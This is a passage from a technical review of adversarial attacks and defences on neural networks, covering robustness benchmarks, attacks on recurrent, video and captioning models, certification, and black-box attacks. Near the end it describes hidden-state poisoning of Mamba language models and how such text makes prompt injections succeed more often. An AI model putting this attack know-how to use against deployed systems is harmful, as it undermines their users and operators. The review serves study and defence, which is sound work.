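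Croce and Hein ran the package on more than 50 published defences and, in all but one case, found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported, often by more than ten points. In Valentim and colleagues' tests on adversarially trained networks, two of the package's four parts, FAB and Square, together accounted for less than 0.1 percentage points.

### Why small changes are enough

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly, so small shifts add up over many inputs. This implies that a network does not have to be deep to be vulnerable. Earlier measurements by Szegedy and colleagues fit this explanation. Fooling a purely linear digit classifier took an average change of 0.062 per pixel, and fooling two networks with hidden layers took 0.058 and 0.065.

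The loss is roughly linear only close to an image, though, which is why each small step helps. If it were linear across the whole budget, FGSM would already be the best possible attack and PGD could not improve on it. The fall from 47.88% to 0.13% shows that the loss curves a good deal within 8/255.

It also doesn't explain why training would produce weights that leave a network so exposed. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that images contain patterns that do predict the label but that a small perturbation can reverse. The network learns to use these patterns because training rewards only accuracy.

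A made-up example shows how a pattern can be both predictive and fragile. Suppose each of 3,072 pixel values is on average 0.01 above a midpoint in class A and 0.01 below it in class B, with independent random variation that has a standard deviation of 0.2. A single pixel barely distinguishes the classes, but the sum of all the deviations averages 30.7 in class A, with a standard deviation of about 11. A classifier that checks whether the sum is positive is therefore right 99.7% of the time. If an attacker lowers every value in a class A image by 0.02, which is within a budget of 8/255, the average sum falls to −30.7 and the classifier is right on 0.3% of class A images.

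Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea by altering each CIFAR-10 training image until a network gave it a randomly chosen label, then relabelling the image to match. To a person, the new training set was full of mistakes, such as dogs labelled as cats. A new network trained on this set still classified 63.3% of ordinary test images correctly, where guessing would give 10%. The perturbations must have contained information about real cats and dogs, because the relabelled images had almost no other connection to their new labels.

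Some adversarial perturbations seem to carry no such information and to be plain errors of one particular network. In a published reply, Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which a new network learned nothing useful. The two main explanations are compatible, since the fragile pattern in the pixel-sum example is itself linear.

### Adversarial training and randomized smoothing

If networks rely on fragile patterns because training rewards them, changing the training should help. Adversarial training minimises the loss on the worst perturbation inside the budget instead of on the original image:

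minimise over the weights: the average of max L(x + z, y), over all z with ‖z‖∞ ≤ ε

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so engineers run PGD on each batch of images and train the network on the altered images with their correct labels. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), a large comparison of ways to adapt pretrained image networks, estimates that training with ten attack steps per image takes about ten times as much computation.

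The attack used during training also matters. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on FGSM examples and cut a digit network's error under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%, but this training can leave a network vulnerable to attacks with more steps. Madry and colleagues trained on PGD examples and reported 45.8% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255. A later test of the same defence with AutoAttack measured 44.04%, so the original claim was nearly right, which was unusual for the period.

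TRADES, a widely used alternative, splits the goal in two:

L(x, y) + β · KL(f(x) ‖ f(x′))

In this formula, f(x) is the network's full set of class probabilities. The first term measures the network's error in labeling the original image. The second measures how far the probabilities shift when the attacker replaces x with x′, and β sets the weight of this second term. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* found that TRADES did better overall than ordinary adversarial training, most clearly in large networks.

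Adversarial training comes with no guarantee, since a better attack may always turn up. Randomized smoothing does offer one. In the version by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), the system adds random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the image many times, classifies every noisy copy and returns the most common label. If that label has a probability of at least p under the noise, with p above one half, no change with an L2 size below

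R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the answer. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, R is about 0.58. Because the system can only estimate p from samples, the guarantee carries a small, stated chance of error.

On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% accuracy against L2 changes below 0.5. This guarantee is narrow, since changing every value of a 224-by-224 colour photograph by 4/255, the usual ImageNet budget, produces an L2 change of about 6.1. The system also has to classify many noisy copies of each image, which slows every prediction.

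### Whether convolution itself matters

Some researchers have argued that vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and relate them through attention, resist attacks better than convolutional networks. A fair comparison needs networks of similar size and training. Each of the four rows below therefore compares two networks from the same paper, taken from the model table that Croce and colleagues maintain. The figures are robust accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack, with an L∞ budget of 4/255.

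| Convolutional network | Robust accuracy | Transformer | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L | 58.48% | Swin-L | 59.56% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 55.82% | Swin-B | 56.16% |
| ConvNeXt-B + ConvStem | 56.14% | ViT-B + ConvStem | 54.66% |
| ConvNeXt-T + ConvStem | 49.46% | ViT-S + ConvStem | 48.08% |

No gap exceeds 1.5 points, and each type scores higher twice. Differences among convolutional networks are much larger. An adversarially trained ResNet-50, an older design about the same size as ConvNeXt-T, scores 34.96% in the same table, although its training recipe was also older.

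"ConvStem" means that a few convolutional layers process the image before the rest of the network. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023), the source of the last two rows, found that this small change noticeably raised robustness, including against L1 and L2 attacks, which were not used in training. The modified ConvNeXt was the most robust within the L∞ budget, and the modified transformer was the most robust against L1 and L2 attacks. Because that transformer begins with convolutions, these results don't compare a convolutional network with a pure transformer.

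Convolutional networks seem to have an advantage when training data is scarce. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* covers 40 pretrained networks with 5 to 90 million parameters, adapted to six datasets and tested on clean images, three kinds of adversarial perturbation and ordinary corruptions such as blur. Convolutional networks pretrained on large labelled datasets often performed best. This result may not hold for larger networks or for training from scratch.

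Testing architectures without adversarial training shows how much robustness the design alone provides. Valentim and colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm to modify convolutional networks over 100 generations, keeping those that combined high accuracy with resistance to FGSM. They chose this weak attack because a stronger one would have reduced every candidate's accuracy to nearly zero, leaving no basis for selection. Under FGSM, the best evolved network reached 47.88% accuracy, compared with 39.73% for its starting design. Under PGD, both were close to zero, so the search had mostly improved resistance to one-step attacks.

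Even after adversarial training, the evolved design did worse than the starting design within the L∞ budget, despite having about eight times as many parameters. AutoAttack left 40.40% of the evolved design's correctly classified images correct, compared with 47.13% for the starting design. The paper's abstract gives the 40% as overall accuracy, but the network classifies only 84.08% of clean images correctly, so its robust accuracy over the whole test set is 33.96%. Under an L2 budget of 0.5, the evolved design was ahead by about ten points.

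Shankar, Dogga and Cohen (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Adversarial Robustness in CNN and CNN-ANFIS Architectures*, replaced the final layers of three convolutional networks with a classifier based on fuzzy rules. They conclude that the change makes ResNet18 more robust, but on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 under PGD, its two versions scored 26.66% and 26.60%, a difference of only 0.06 points. The fuzzy version gained up to 4.7 points on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, and up to 3 points on MNIST. But the MNIST results give reason to doubt the attack. Networks with no defence kept 84% to 98% accuracy at ε = 0.3, even though FGSM had broken a digit network with a smaller budget in 2014. Their step size was ε/35, so PGD needs 35 steps to move from the original image to the edge of the budget, and they do not state how many they ran. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, PGD also did less damage to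 all six networks than the gradient-free Square attack, although a properly configured white-box attack should do at least as much damage as one that uses only outputs.

### The best robust accuracy so far, and its price

On 2 April 2026, the top network on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 had 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy. It is a convolutional network, WideResNet-94-16, trained with 300 million additional synthetic images. An ordinarily trained WideResNet on the same list has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy. The top network and the newest entries all date from 2024, so the lack of recent progress at the top may partly reflect a lack of submissions.

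Some rankings put another network first. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists MeanSparse as the most robust, at 75.28%, which is its score under standard AutoAttack. An attack adapted to MeanSparse's unusual activation layer lowered that score to 73.10%, and RobustBench ranks networks by the lowest score anyone has established.

On 22 May 2026, the highest entry for ImageNet at 4/255 in Croce and colleagues' model table was a Swin-L transformer with 59.68%. The best purely convolutional network was the ConvNeXt-L above, with 58.48%. The table omits a few models from the full leaderboard, and also the network in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024), which reached 71.0% under AutoAttack with a billion parameters and a billion training images. Scale evidently helps a lot, though few organisations could afford to repeat that training.

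A robust network's loss of accuracy on unaltered images depends on which ordinary network it is compared with. The CIFAR-10 leader is only 1.1 points behind RobustBench's ordinary WideResNet, but the WideResNet is much smaller and was trained without synthetic data. The leader is 5.8 points behind the best ordinary classifier on record. Bunzel compared robust networks with ordinary ones of the same architecture and found average losses of 7.9 points on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 14.0 on CIFAR-100, though only ten CIFAR-100 networks had an exact match.

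Robustness to small perturbations does not carry over to every other kind of change, either. Croce and colleagues added heavy artificial fog to 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The ordinary network classified 74.4% of them correctly, while three adversarially trained networks classified between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. Adversarial training does help on CIFAR-10 on average across many kinds of corruption, but a network meant for a camera used in fog would still have to be tested on foggy images.

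## Attacking a recurrent network through its time steps

The attacks in the previous section need the slope of the loss with respect to each input value, and a recurrent network's loop seemed to prevent that calculation. The 2015 paper that introduced the saliency attack on image networks left this problem for future work. A year later, Papernot and colleagues solved it by unrolling the network, a technique engineers had used for training since the 1980s.

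### The loop written out as layers

The loop is only a shorthand. The state at step 3 depends on the state at step 2, never on itself, so for an input with three steps the network computes:

h(1) = φ(w·h(0) + u·x(1) + b)

h(2) = φ(w·h(1) + u·x(2) + b)

h(3) = φ(w·h(2) + u·x(3) + b)

This is an ordinary three-layer network, except that the layers share the same weights and each one receives a new piece of the input. Sharing weights complicates training, which has to add up each weight's slopes over every step where it appears, but not the attack, because each input value enters at only one step.

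To find how an early input affects a late state, the attacker multiplies the slopes along the chain. Write a(t) for the sum inside φ at step t. For a network with a single hidden value, the slope of the state at step T for the input at step k is

∂h(T)/∂x(k) = u·φ′(a(k)) · ∏ w·φ′(a(t)), with t running from k + 1 to T

When φ is the hyperbolic tangent, φ′(a(t)) equals 1 − h(t)². With many hidden values, w becomes a matrix, and the attacker multiplies together one matrix for each time step.

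Take the network h(t) = tanh(0.5·h(t−1) + x(t)) with h(0) = 0, and suppose that a positive final state means class A and a negative one class B. For the inputs 0.2, −0.1 and 0.1, the calculation gives:

| Step | Input | State | Slope of the final state | Change that flips the class if only this input moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.197 | 0.24 | 0.41 |
| 2 | −0.1 | −0.001 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
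| 3 | 0.1 | 0.099 | 0.99 | 0.10 |

The final state is 0.099, so the network outputs class A. All three slopes are positive, so FGSM with ε = 0.06 lowers every input by 0.06. Based on the slopes, the final state should fall by 0.06 × (0.24 + 0.50 + 0.99), or about 0.10. Running the network on the altered inputs gives −0.005, which is class B. Lowering only the last input by 0.06 leaves the final state at 0.039, still class A. With this ε, the attack works only because small changes at several steps add up in the state.

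### What vanishing gradients do to an attack

In this network, each step further back at least halves the slope. An input 20 steps before the end has a slope below one millionth, so a small change to it has almost no effect on the final state. Even a very long sequence helps the attacker little, because the slopes add up to at most 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, which is less than 2. An L∞ budget of ε therefore can't move the final state by more than 2ε. A linear score over an image has no such limit, because every added pixel adds to the total.

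That protection comes from forgetting, and a network that forgets so quickly is no use for a task that depends on early inputs. The LSTM's designers built it to remember. Its memory cell follows

c(t) = f(t)·c(t−1) + i(t)·g(t)

where f is the forget gate, i the input gate and g the new content. Along the direct path from cell to cell, each step multiplies the slope by f. With f = 0.98, an input still has 67% of its direct effect 20 steps later. The mechanism that lets an engineer train the network on long sequences also preserves the effect of an early perturbation.

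A tiny slope can also mislead a tester, because it describes only the effect of small changes. An attacker who can replace a whole word or sensor reading may still have a large effect. A state close to 1 or −1 also flattens the slope, as near-certain outputs did in the PDF detectors, although a larger change might move the state back to where it responds. If the slope halves at every step, rounding in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic turns it into exactly zero after about 150 steps, and a sign attack then leaves inputs that far back unchanged. A tester whose gradient attack fails on a long sequence should plot the slopes by step before calling the network robust.

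### A review classifier and its word-by-word attack

Papernot and colleagues tried the method on an LSTM that labels film reviews positive or negative. The program uses a 10,000-word dictionary to replace each word with an embedding of 128 numbers. The LSTM processes the embeddings in order, another layer averages its outputs over all the steps, and a softmax layer produces the two probabilities. Because of the averaging, every word has a short path to the output, so vanishing gradients matter less than in a network that uses only its final state.

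The input gradient gives a direction for each of a word's 128 numbers, but an attacker can't simply follow it, because almost every point in that space corresponds to no word at all. The algorithm therefore works like this:

1. Record the label the network gives the review.
2. Pick a word in the review.
3. Compute the slope of that label's score for each number in the word's embedding, and keep only the signs.
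4. Subtract each dictionary word's embedding from the current word's, and choose the dictionary word whose differences best match those signs.
5. Replace the word, and repeat from step 2 until the label changes.

Suppose an embedding has three numbers, the current word is (0.3, −0.2, 0.5), and the signs of the slopes are +, −, +. Subtracting a candidate at (0.1, 0.4, 0.2) from the current word gives 0.2, −0.6 and 0.3, which match all three signs. Moving to that candidate lowers the first and third numbers and raises the second, and each change should lower the score. A candidate at (0.6, 0.1, 0.4) matches only the second and third signs, so the algorithm prefers the first candidate. The choice doesn't depend on the distance between the words or on their meaning.

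The attack changed the label of every one of 2,000 reviews. On average, it replaced 9.18 of a review's 71.06 words, or about one in eight. In one short review, "I wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night", replacing "I" with "Excellent" changed the label. An attacker might need fewer replacements, since the algorithm has no rule for choosing which word to replace next and a better order could lower the average.

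The 100% success rate was measured on 2,000 reviews from the training set, on which the network had reached 100% accuracy. Its accuracy on new reviews was only 78.21%, which suggests that it had partly memorised its training data, and Papernot and colleagues give no attack success rate for new reviews. The attacker also had full access to the network. A person would not write a sentence that begins "Excellent wouldn't rent", and the paper leaves this weakness to future work. Later word-level attacks, covered in the section on text, restrict the replacements to words that fit.

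Papernot and colleagues also attacked a small recurrent network that outputs a sequence. They trained it on 100 synthetic pairs of sequences, each ten steps long, with five numbers per input step and three per output step. They designed the data so that each output depended strongly on the input one or two steps earlier. The attacker wants to change particular outputs and leave the others alone, so the most useful inputs have a large gradient for the chosen output step and small gradients for the rest. To alter one value at output step 5 and another at step 8, the attack made large changes to one input value at step 4 and one at step 6. These gaps match the delays in the data, so the attack had found the right connections. However, this is a single example, with no reported success rate.

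### Attacks computed while the sequence arrives

Unrolling requires the complete sequence. Someone who wants to disturb a live signal has to choose each change before the next input exists. Deka, Stipanović and Tomlin (2020), in *Dynamically Computing Adversarial Perturbations for Recurrent Neural Networks*, treated this as a control problem, with the hidden state as the thing to steer and the perturbation as the steering. The attacker picks a function V of the hidden state that falls as the network settles on the right class, and at each step adds

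d = α · sign(∂V/∂h · ∂h/∂x)

which pushes V up as fast as a change of size α can. The calculation uses the current input and the current state, and no future inputs, so its cost grows only in proportion to the length of the sequence. The attacker does need the state, which in practice means running a copy of the network alongside the target from the first step.

One test used a plain recurrent network that reads MNIST digits one row of pixels at a time. Its accuracy fell from 96% on unaltered images to 61.34% with perturbations of 0.05 and 29.76% with perturbations of 0.1, although the attack chose the changes to each row without using the rows below. On a GRU that recognises activities from motion sensors, the attack's success depended heavily on the class. It changed the label of every sitting and standing signal in the sample but only 20.97% of those recorded lying down. Targeted attacks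 could turn standing into sitting every time but almost never turned anything into lying down.

Choosing each change without knowing the future can weaken the attack. In the worked example above, lowering the state at every step is also the best way to lower the final state, because w is positive. If w were −0.5, a lower state at step 2 would raise the state at step 3. Lowering every input by ε would then move the final state by about 0.75ε, less than half of the 1.75ε an attacker could achieve by planning ahead. Deka and colleagues compared their step-by-step attack with one that optimised over the whole signal, on a toy network that sorts sine waves by frequency. In the example they show, both attacks made the network choose the wrong class with more than 94% confidence, so planning gained little there, but we can't tell how often that holds from one example on a network with two hidden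 values.

### Video classifiers and image captioners

Some systems put a convolutional network in front of a recurrent one. In a video classifier of this kind, the CNN turns each frame into a list of features and the RNN combines them over time. The whole system is differentiable, so the attacker can compute the gradient from the label back through the recurrent steps and the convolutions to the pixels of any frame.

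Wei, Zhu and Su (2018), in *Sparse Adversarial Perturbations for Videos*, asked how few frames an attacker has to change. They penalised the perturbation's L2,1 norm, which is the sum of its L2 norms in each frame. This penalty favours leaving whole frames untouched. For example, perturbations of size 3 and 4 in two frames have an L2,1 norm of 7, while a perturbation of size 5 in only one of them has an L2,1 norm of 5. The ordinary L2 norm is 5 in both cases.

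On UCF101, a collection of short clips of 101 human actions, the perturbation shrank towards zero over the course of the clip, yet the network still mislabelled the later, nearly clean frames. Wei and colleagues then allowed changes only at the start of each 40-frame clip:

| Frames changed | Clips misclassified | Average size of the perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100% | 0.07 |
| 8 | 100% | 0.61 |
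| 4 | 91.8% | 1.05 |
| 1 | 59.7% | 1.93 |

The attack on one frame needed a perturbation about 28 times as large by this measure, although the published frames still look unaltered. The effect also wears off. In one clip with eight altered frames, the network labelled the last four frames correctly again.

*Sparse Adversarial Video Attacks with Spatial Transformations* (2021) is evidence against attributing all of this to the recurrent network's memory. It reports success rates of 99.5% to 100% from altering one frame on I3D, a video classifier that has no recurrent layer and instead runs its convolutions across time as well as space. A single frame can therefore be enough even without a hidden state. The difference between these rates and those of Wei and colleagues is not a comparison of architectures, because the 2021 attack could also shift the picture slightly and searched for the most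 influential frame, while Wei and colleagues used the earliest.

Image captioners use the recurrent part differently. The CNN summarises the picture, and an LSTM then writes the caption one word at a time, with each word serving as input to the next step. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples*, attacked a captioner called Show-and-Tell. Their loss is Carlini and Wagner's score comparison, added up over the positions in the sentence:

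Σₜ max(maxₖ zₜ(k) − zₜ(Sₜ), −κ), with k running over all words except Sₜ

Here Sₜ is the target word at position t, zₜ holds the network's scores for every word, and κ is again the required margin. While computing this loss, the attacker feeds the LSTM the earlier words of the target caption instead of the words it generates, because one wrong generated word early on would change the input to every later step.

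On 1,000 photographs, each assigned another image's caption as its target, the attack produced the exact target caption 95.8% of the time. In one example from the paper, the model captions an altered photograph of a stop sign as a teddy bear on a bed. The average perturbation had an L2 size of 2.213, with pixels scaled from −1 to 1. At this CNN's usual input size of 299 by 299 pixels, that is typically about half a brightness level per pixel value. As with the panda, a tester should therefore check the result on a saved image file.

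Chen and colleagues also tried attacking only the CNN, using standard attacks on image classifiers. These reached their target class on the CNN every time, but the class appeared in the caption in only 22.4% of cases for Carlini and Wagner's attack and 34.5% for an iterative version of FGSM, even though a caption that mentioned "food" counted as a success when the target was broccoli. Chen and colleagues conclude that captioners are inherently harder to attack than classifiers, and *Controlled Caption Generation for Images Through Adversarial Attacks* (2021) agrees. But their attack on the whole captioner produced the exact target sentence 95.8% of the time, so the difficulty seems to lie more in designing the loss than in any robustness of the captioner. The practical lesson for testers is to attack the whole system, because a captioner that survives an attack on its image classifier may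 still be vulnerable to an attack on the full model.

### Are recurrent networks harder to fool than convolutional ones?

An early change to the input can affect every later time step if the network retains old inputs, but a network that forgets them limits the effect, as the bound of 2ε showed.

Wei and colleagues' experiments come closest to isolating the effect of memory. They kept the convolutional part of the network, varied what came after it, and attacked each version by altering the first 20 of 40 frames. The attack fooled the LSTM and GRU versions on 100% of clips, the plain recurrent version on 95.2%, and a version that averaged the frames on 87.3%. Perturbations computed for the averaging version fooled the LSTM version more often (96.8%) than the network they were made for. Wei and colleagues attribute this to long memory, which fits the arithmetic of the forget gate. However,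 memory should make an attack on only the early frames more effective, so the gap might have been smaller or absent if the attacker had changed every frame.

A June 2026 study seems to offer a direct answer. Raj, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, compared a "CNN" and an LSTM on 246,283 records of network traffic and recommend CNN-based detectors for hostile environments. Their accuracies under attack were:

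| Attack and budget | "CNN" | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.1% | 99.4% |
| FGSM, 0.01 | 95.5% | 85.0% |
| FGSM, 0.05 | 56.1% | 58.3% |
| FGSM, 0.1 | 49.5% | 51.3% |
| PGD, 0.01 | 85.4% | 68.6% |
| PGD, 0.05 | 45.3% | 49.0% |
| PGD, 0.1 | 28.7% | 29.6% |

The results are mixed, with the CNN well ahead at the smallest budget and the LSTM slightly ahead at both larger ones. They also don't show how convolution compares with recurrence, because both networks are effectively feed-forward. The "CNN" consists of six fully connected layers and has no convolutional filters. The LSTM receives all 30 features of a record as a single time step, so its recurrence is never used. Raj and colleagues suggest that the LSTM's gates might filter out small perturbations as noise, but the forget gate acts on memory from earlier steps, and with one step there is none. The two networks also differ in their dropout,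 normalisation and learning rate, any of which could account for the gap at 0.01.

A fair test would give both architectures the same sequences in a task where order matters, and would attack each through its own gradients at every step. The networks would also need similar size, training and clean accuracy. The tests on text discussed later at least use the same sentences for CNNs and LSTMs. No evidence so far justifies choosing or avoiding a recurrent network for its robustness alone.

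### Certifying a recurrent network

Like the randomized smoothing described earlier, certification of a recurrent network aims to guarantee that no attack within the budget can change the label. The usual method is to compute bounds on the network's output.

In the three-step example, if every input can move by up to 0.05 in either direction, the first state lies between tanh(0.15) ≈ 0.149 and tanh(0.25) ≈ 0.245. Carrying these bounds forward puts the second state between −0.075 and 0.072 and the final state at 0.012 or higher. Since the final state stays positive, no attack within 0.05 changes the class. The earlier attack succeeded at 0.06, so the smallest successful budget is between 0.05 and 0.06.

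Simple ranges work here because the network has one hidden value and positive weights. In larger networks they become far too wide. Suppose two hidden values both equal the same input, which lies between −0.1 and 0.1. Their difference is always zero, but a method that stores only the two ranges must allow anything from −0.2 to 0.2. Such errors are a serious problem in recurrent networks, because each input affects every later state and the errors build up from step to step.

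*POPQORN* (Ko, Lyu and colleagues, 2019) gave the first certified bounds for plain recurrent networks, LSTMs and GRUs. The method encloses each curved function between two straight lines, then substitutes those lines backwards from the output to the first step to get upper and lower limits that are linear in the inputs. An LSTM also multiplies gates by states, and because each product depends on two variables, the method encloses it between planes instead of lines. It then searches for the largest ε at which the correct class's lower limit is still above every other class's upper limit. The certified ε generally shrank as the number of steps grew. The calculation was also slow, taking about four hours on 16 graphics processors to certify 1,000 inputs for an LSTM with 4 steps, and a day for one with 14.

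Cert-RNN, a later method, encloses the possible states in a zonotope, a shape that records which uncertainties the values share. In the example of two equal values, both become 0.1·e, where e is the same unknown between −1 and 1, so their difference is exactly zero. According to *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022), Cert-RNN's main improvements on POPQORN were keeping these relations and handling the nonlinear functions faster.

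A certificate also depends on which steps the attacker may change. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2023), in *RNN-Guard*, point out that a network can be safe against any change to one step and still fail when several steps change together, as the worked example did with its last input. Ko and colleagues derive POPQORN's formulas for changes at every step and treat a single step as a special case, so *RNN-Guard* overstates POPQORN's limits when it describes both POPQORN and Cert-RNN as covering only one altered step.

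RNN-Guard allows for changes at every time step and tightens its bounds by intersecting two zonotopes. On film reviews, with an LSTM of 32 hidden units, it certified 14.81% of the test set, compared with 6.80% for a single zonotope. Zhang and colleagues also used the bounds during training, which had a much bigger effect. With a budget of 0.03 on each number in the word embeddings, certified accuracy rose from 0.41% for an ordinarily trained LSTM to 65.29% for one trained with RNN-Guard. Accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 75.24% to 73.94%, and each pass through the training data took about an hour instead of 9.4 seconds.

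The ordinary network's true robust accuracy lies somewhere between 0.41% and the 44.70% measured under PGD, so an attacker couldn't necessarily flip nearly every review. The wide gap shows how loose the bounds are on a network that wasn't trained for them.

The published figures for RNN-Guard training conflict. The LSTM has a certified accuracy of 65.29%, which means no attack within the budget can push its accuracy below that. Yet a stronger, adaptive attack reportedly reduced it to 56.80% under what should be the same settings. The plain recurrent network has the same certified accuracy but scored 61.37% under attack. Either the attack went outside the budget, the two tests used different networks or data, or the certificate has an error. Until the cause is known, readers shouldn't rely on the 65.29% figure.

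Even a sound certificate of this kind would guarantee little about robustness to word replacement. It covers small shifts in a word's embedding, and a region of 0.03 around that embedding probably contains no other word's embedding.

### State-space models

Recurrence has returned in a newer form. State-space models such as Mamba also carry a hidden state from step to step, and engineers use them for long texts because their cost grows only in proportion to length. The core of such a model is

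h(t) = A(t)·h(t−1) + B(t)·x(t), with output y(t) = C(t)·h(t)

The state does not pass through a tanh, so within a layer the slope from one state to a later one is the product of the A's in between. In Mamba, the current input sets B, C and a step size Δ. B controls what enters the state, C controls what the model reads out, and Δ determines how much A keeps of the old state. Attackers can therefore influence these settings as well as the state's content.

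In early tests on images, *Understanding Robustness of Visual State Space Models for Image Classification* (2024) found VMamba, a version of Mamba that scans a picture patch by patch, more robust to adversarial attack than Transformers. The survey *Mamba in Vision* (2024) adds that the advantage was clearest in small models and that robustness fell as the models grew. According to the survey, the parameters B and C were the weak points, while Δ gave some protection against white-box attacks.

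On long texts, however, Mamba can be easier to attack than a Transformer. *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (2026) describes inputs that overwrite the hidden state, so that the model loses information from earlier in the text. A large step size Δ could cause this. If the old state is multiplied by e^(−Δ), a step size of 0.01 keeps 99% of it and a step size of 5 keeps 0.7%. A Transformer has direct access to the earlier words, so it has no single state for an attacker to erase. In the paper's tests of retrieving information from long texts, these inputs severely degraded Mamba but not Transformers. Some of the inputs needed no optimisation, while others used the model's weights.

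The attack adds text instead of making a small change to every value, so it doesn't contradict the results on images. It also affects models that are only partly recurrent. In Jamba-1.7-Mini, which combines Mamba layers with attention, placing similar text before a prompt injection (an instruction hidden in the input to hijack the model) made the injection succeed more often.

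## Attacking without the network's gradients

Most of the attacks described so far need the network's weights. A tester who cannot read them can attack a similar network and try the result on the target, or send the target many slightly different inputs and watch how its outputs change. If the target plays a game or acts in some other shared environment, the tester can also train an opponent to beat it.

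### Training a substitute

The similar network is called the substitute. If a suitable substitute is already public, the attack needs no queries before the final input.

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, showed how to build a substitute from the target's labels alone, without its training data:

1. Collect a few images of each class.
2. Ask the target to label them.
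3. Train a substitute on those labels.
4. Make a new image from each existing one by moving every pixel up or down by 0.1, following the sign of the substitute's gradient for that image's label.
5. Return to step 2 with the enlarged set.

Step 4 generates images in directions where the substitute's output changes quickly, because the target's labels are most informative there. Substitutes trained on random noise learned nothing useful. Each round doubles the set, so 100 images become 6,400 after six rounds. The attacker can limit this growth by generating new images from only a random sample of the set. If the set doubles for three rounds and then grows by 400 images in each of the next three, the total is 2,000.

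The main test used MetaMind, an online service that trained a digit classifier on uploaded images and returned only labels. The substitute began with 100 digits drawn on a laptop trackpad and reached an accuracy of 67.00%, yet 78.72% of the FGSM examples made with it fooled the target at ε = 0.3. Starting from 150 MNIST images raised that to 84.24%. Similar attacks on models hosted by Amazon and Google had success rates of 96.19% and 88.94%. Papernot and colleagues had created all these target models through their own accounts, so the results don't show a successful attack on a model in commercial use.

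The attack also allowed large perturbations, and transfer depends heavily on their size. Against a locally trained digit network, the transfer rate was 85.22% at ε = 0.5 but only 22.35% at ε = 0.25.

They conclude that the substitute's architecture has a limited effect. However, across nine substitutes for the same target at ε = 0.4, transfer ranged from 43.48% to 75.74%. The best substitute had the same architecture as the target, and removing all the convolutional layers caused the largest drop. A tester who tried only the worst substitute would have found little more than half as many errors as one who used the best, so it makes sense to try several.

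### What predicts transfer

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived a simple estimate. If the loss is roughly linear and the attacker has an L2 budget of ε, then

rise in the target's loss ≈ ε · ‖g‖₂ · cos θ

where g is the target's input gradient and θ is the angle between it and the substitute's gradient. A white-box attacker has the right gradient, so cos θ is 1. If ‖g‖₂ is 5 and ε is 0.5, a white-box attack raises the loss by 2.5, and a substitute with cos θ = 0.2 raises it by 0.5. A cosine of 0.2 means the gradients are 78 degrees apart, which sounds useless. But a random direction among 3,072 values typically has a cosine of about 0.018, and would raise the loss by only 0.045.

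Transfer therefore depends on how sensitive the target is and how closely its gradient aligns with the substitute's. Demontis and colleagues add a third factor, the stability of the substitute's loss. If the loss changes a lot when the substitute is retrained on a fresh sample of similar data, the attack may exploit a quirk that the target doesn't share. Simpler, more strongly regularised models usually have a more stable loss and make better substitutes. The neural networks in their digit experiments had only two hidden layers of 50 units, so this finding may not hold for large convolutional networks.

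Using the whole perturbation budget also helps, because an example that barely crosses the substitute's decision boundary may not cross the target's.

Targeted attacks transfer much less well, because the attacker must produce one particular class on a network whose decision boundaries are unknown. In the MetaMind test, the classifier increasingly labelled altered digits as 4 or 8 as the allowed perturbation grew, and at ε = 0.25 it labelled 89% of the altered 3s as 8s. The attacker could cause errors but had little control over which ones. Yanpei Liu and colleagues found in 2016 that when targeted examples were made on a single ImageNet network, another network almost never assigned them the chosen label, although attacking several substitutes at once helped.

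### Estimating gradients from scores

Some services return a score for each class. An attacker can then measure a slope by nudging one input value up and down by a small amount h:

∂f/∂xᵢ ≈ (f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ)) / 2h

Here eᵢ is 1 at position i and 0 elsewhere. In the four-input network from the earlier FGSM example, raising the second input from 0.50 to 0.51 gives a score of 0.06, and lowering it to 0.49 gives 0.04. The estimated slope is 0.02/0.02 = 1, which is correct.

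Estimating gradients this way takes many queries. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so one gradient takes 6,144 queries and a 20-step PGD attack takes 122,880. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) calculate in *ZOO* that one gradient for Inception-v3, an ImageNet network with 268,203 inputs, would take 536,406 queries. To avoid computing full gradients, their attack updates a few pixels at a time, starting with those likely to matter most, and searches for a coarser perturbation with fewer values.

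Another way to estimate the gradient is to nudge all the pixels at once in random directions and average those directions, weighted by how much each one changes the score. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) combined such estimates with PGD to carry out a targeted attack on Google's Cloud Vision service. *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* (2019) puts the number of queries needed at roughly 20,000 for one image.

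*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019), the gradient-free part of AutoAttack, uses random search instead of estimating a gradient. It starts by adding vertical stripes one pixel wide, each with its colour values shifted by +ε or −ε. It then picks a square at random, sets the shift in each colour channel inside it to +ε or −ε, and keeps the change if the loss improves. The squares shrink as the search goes on.

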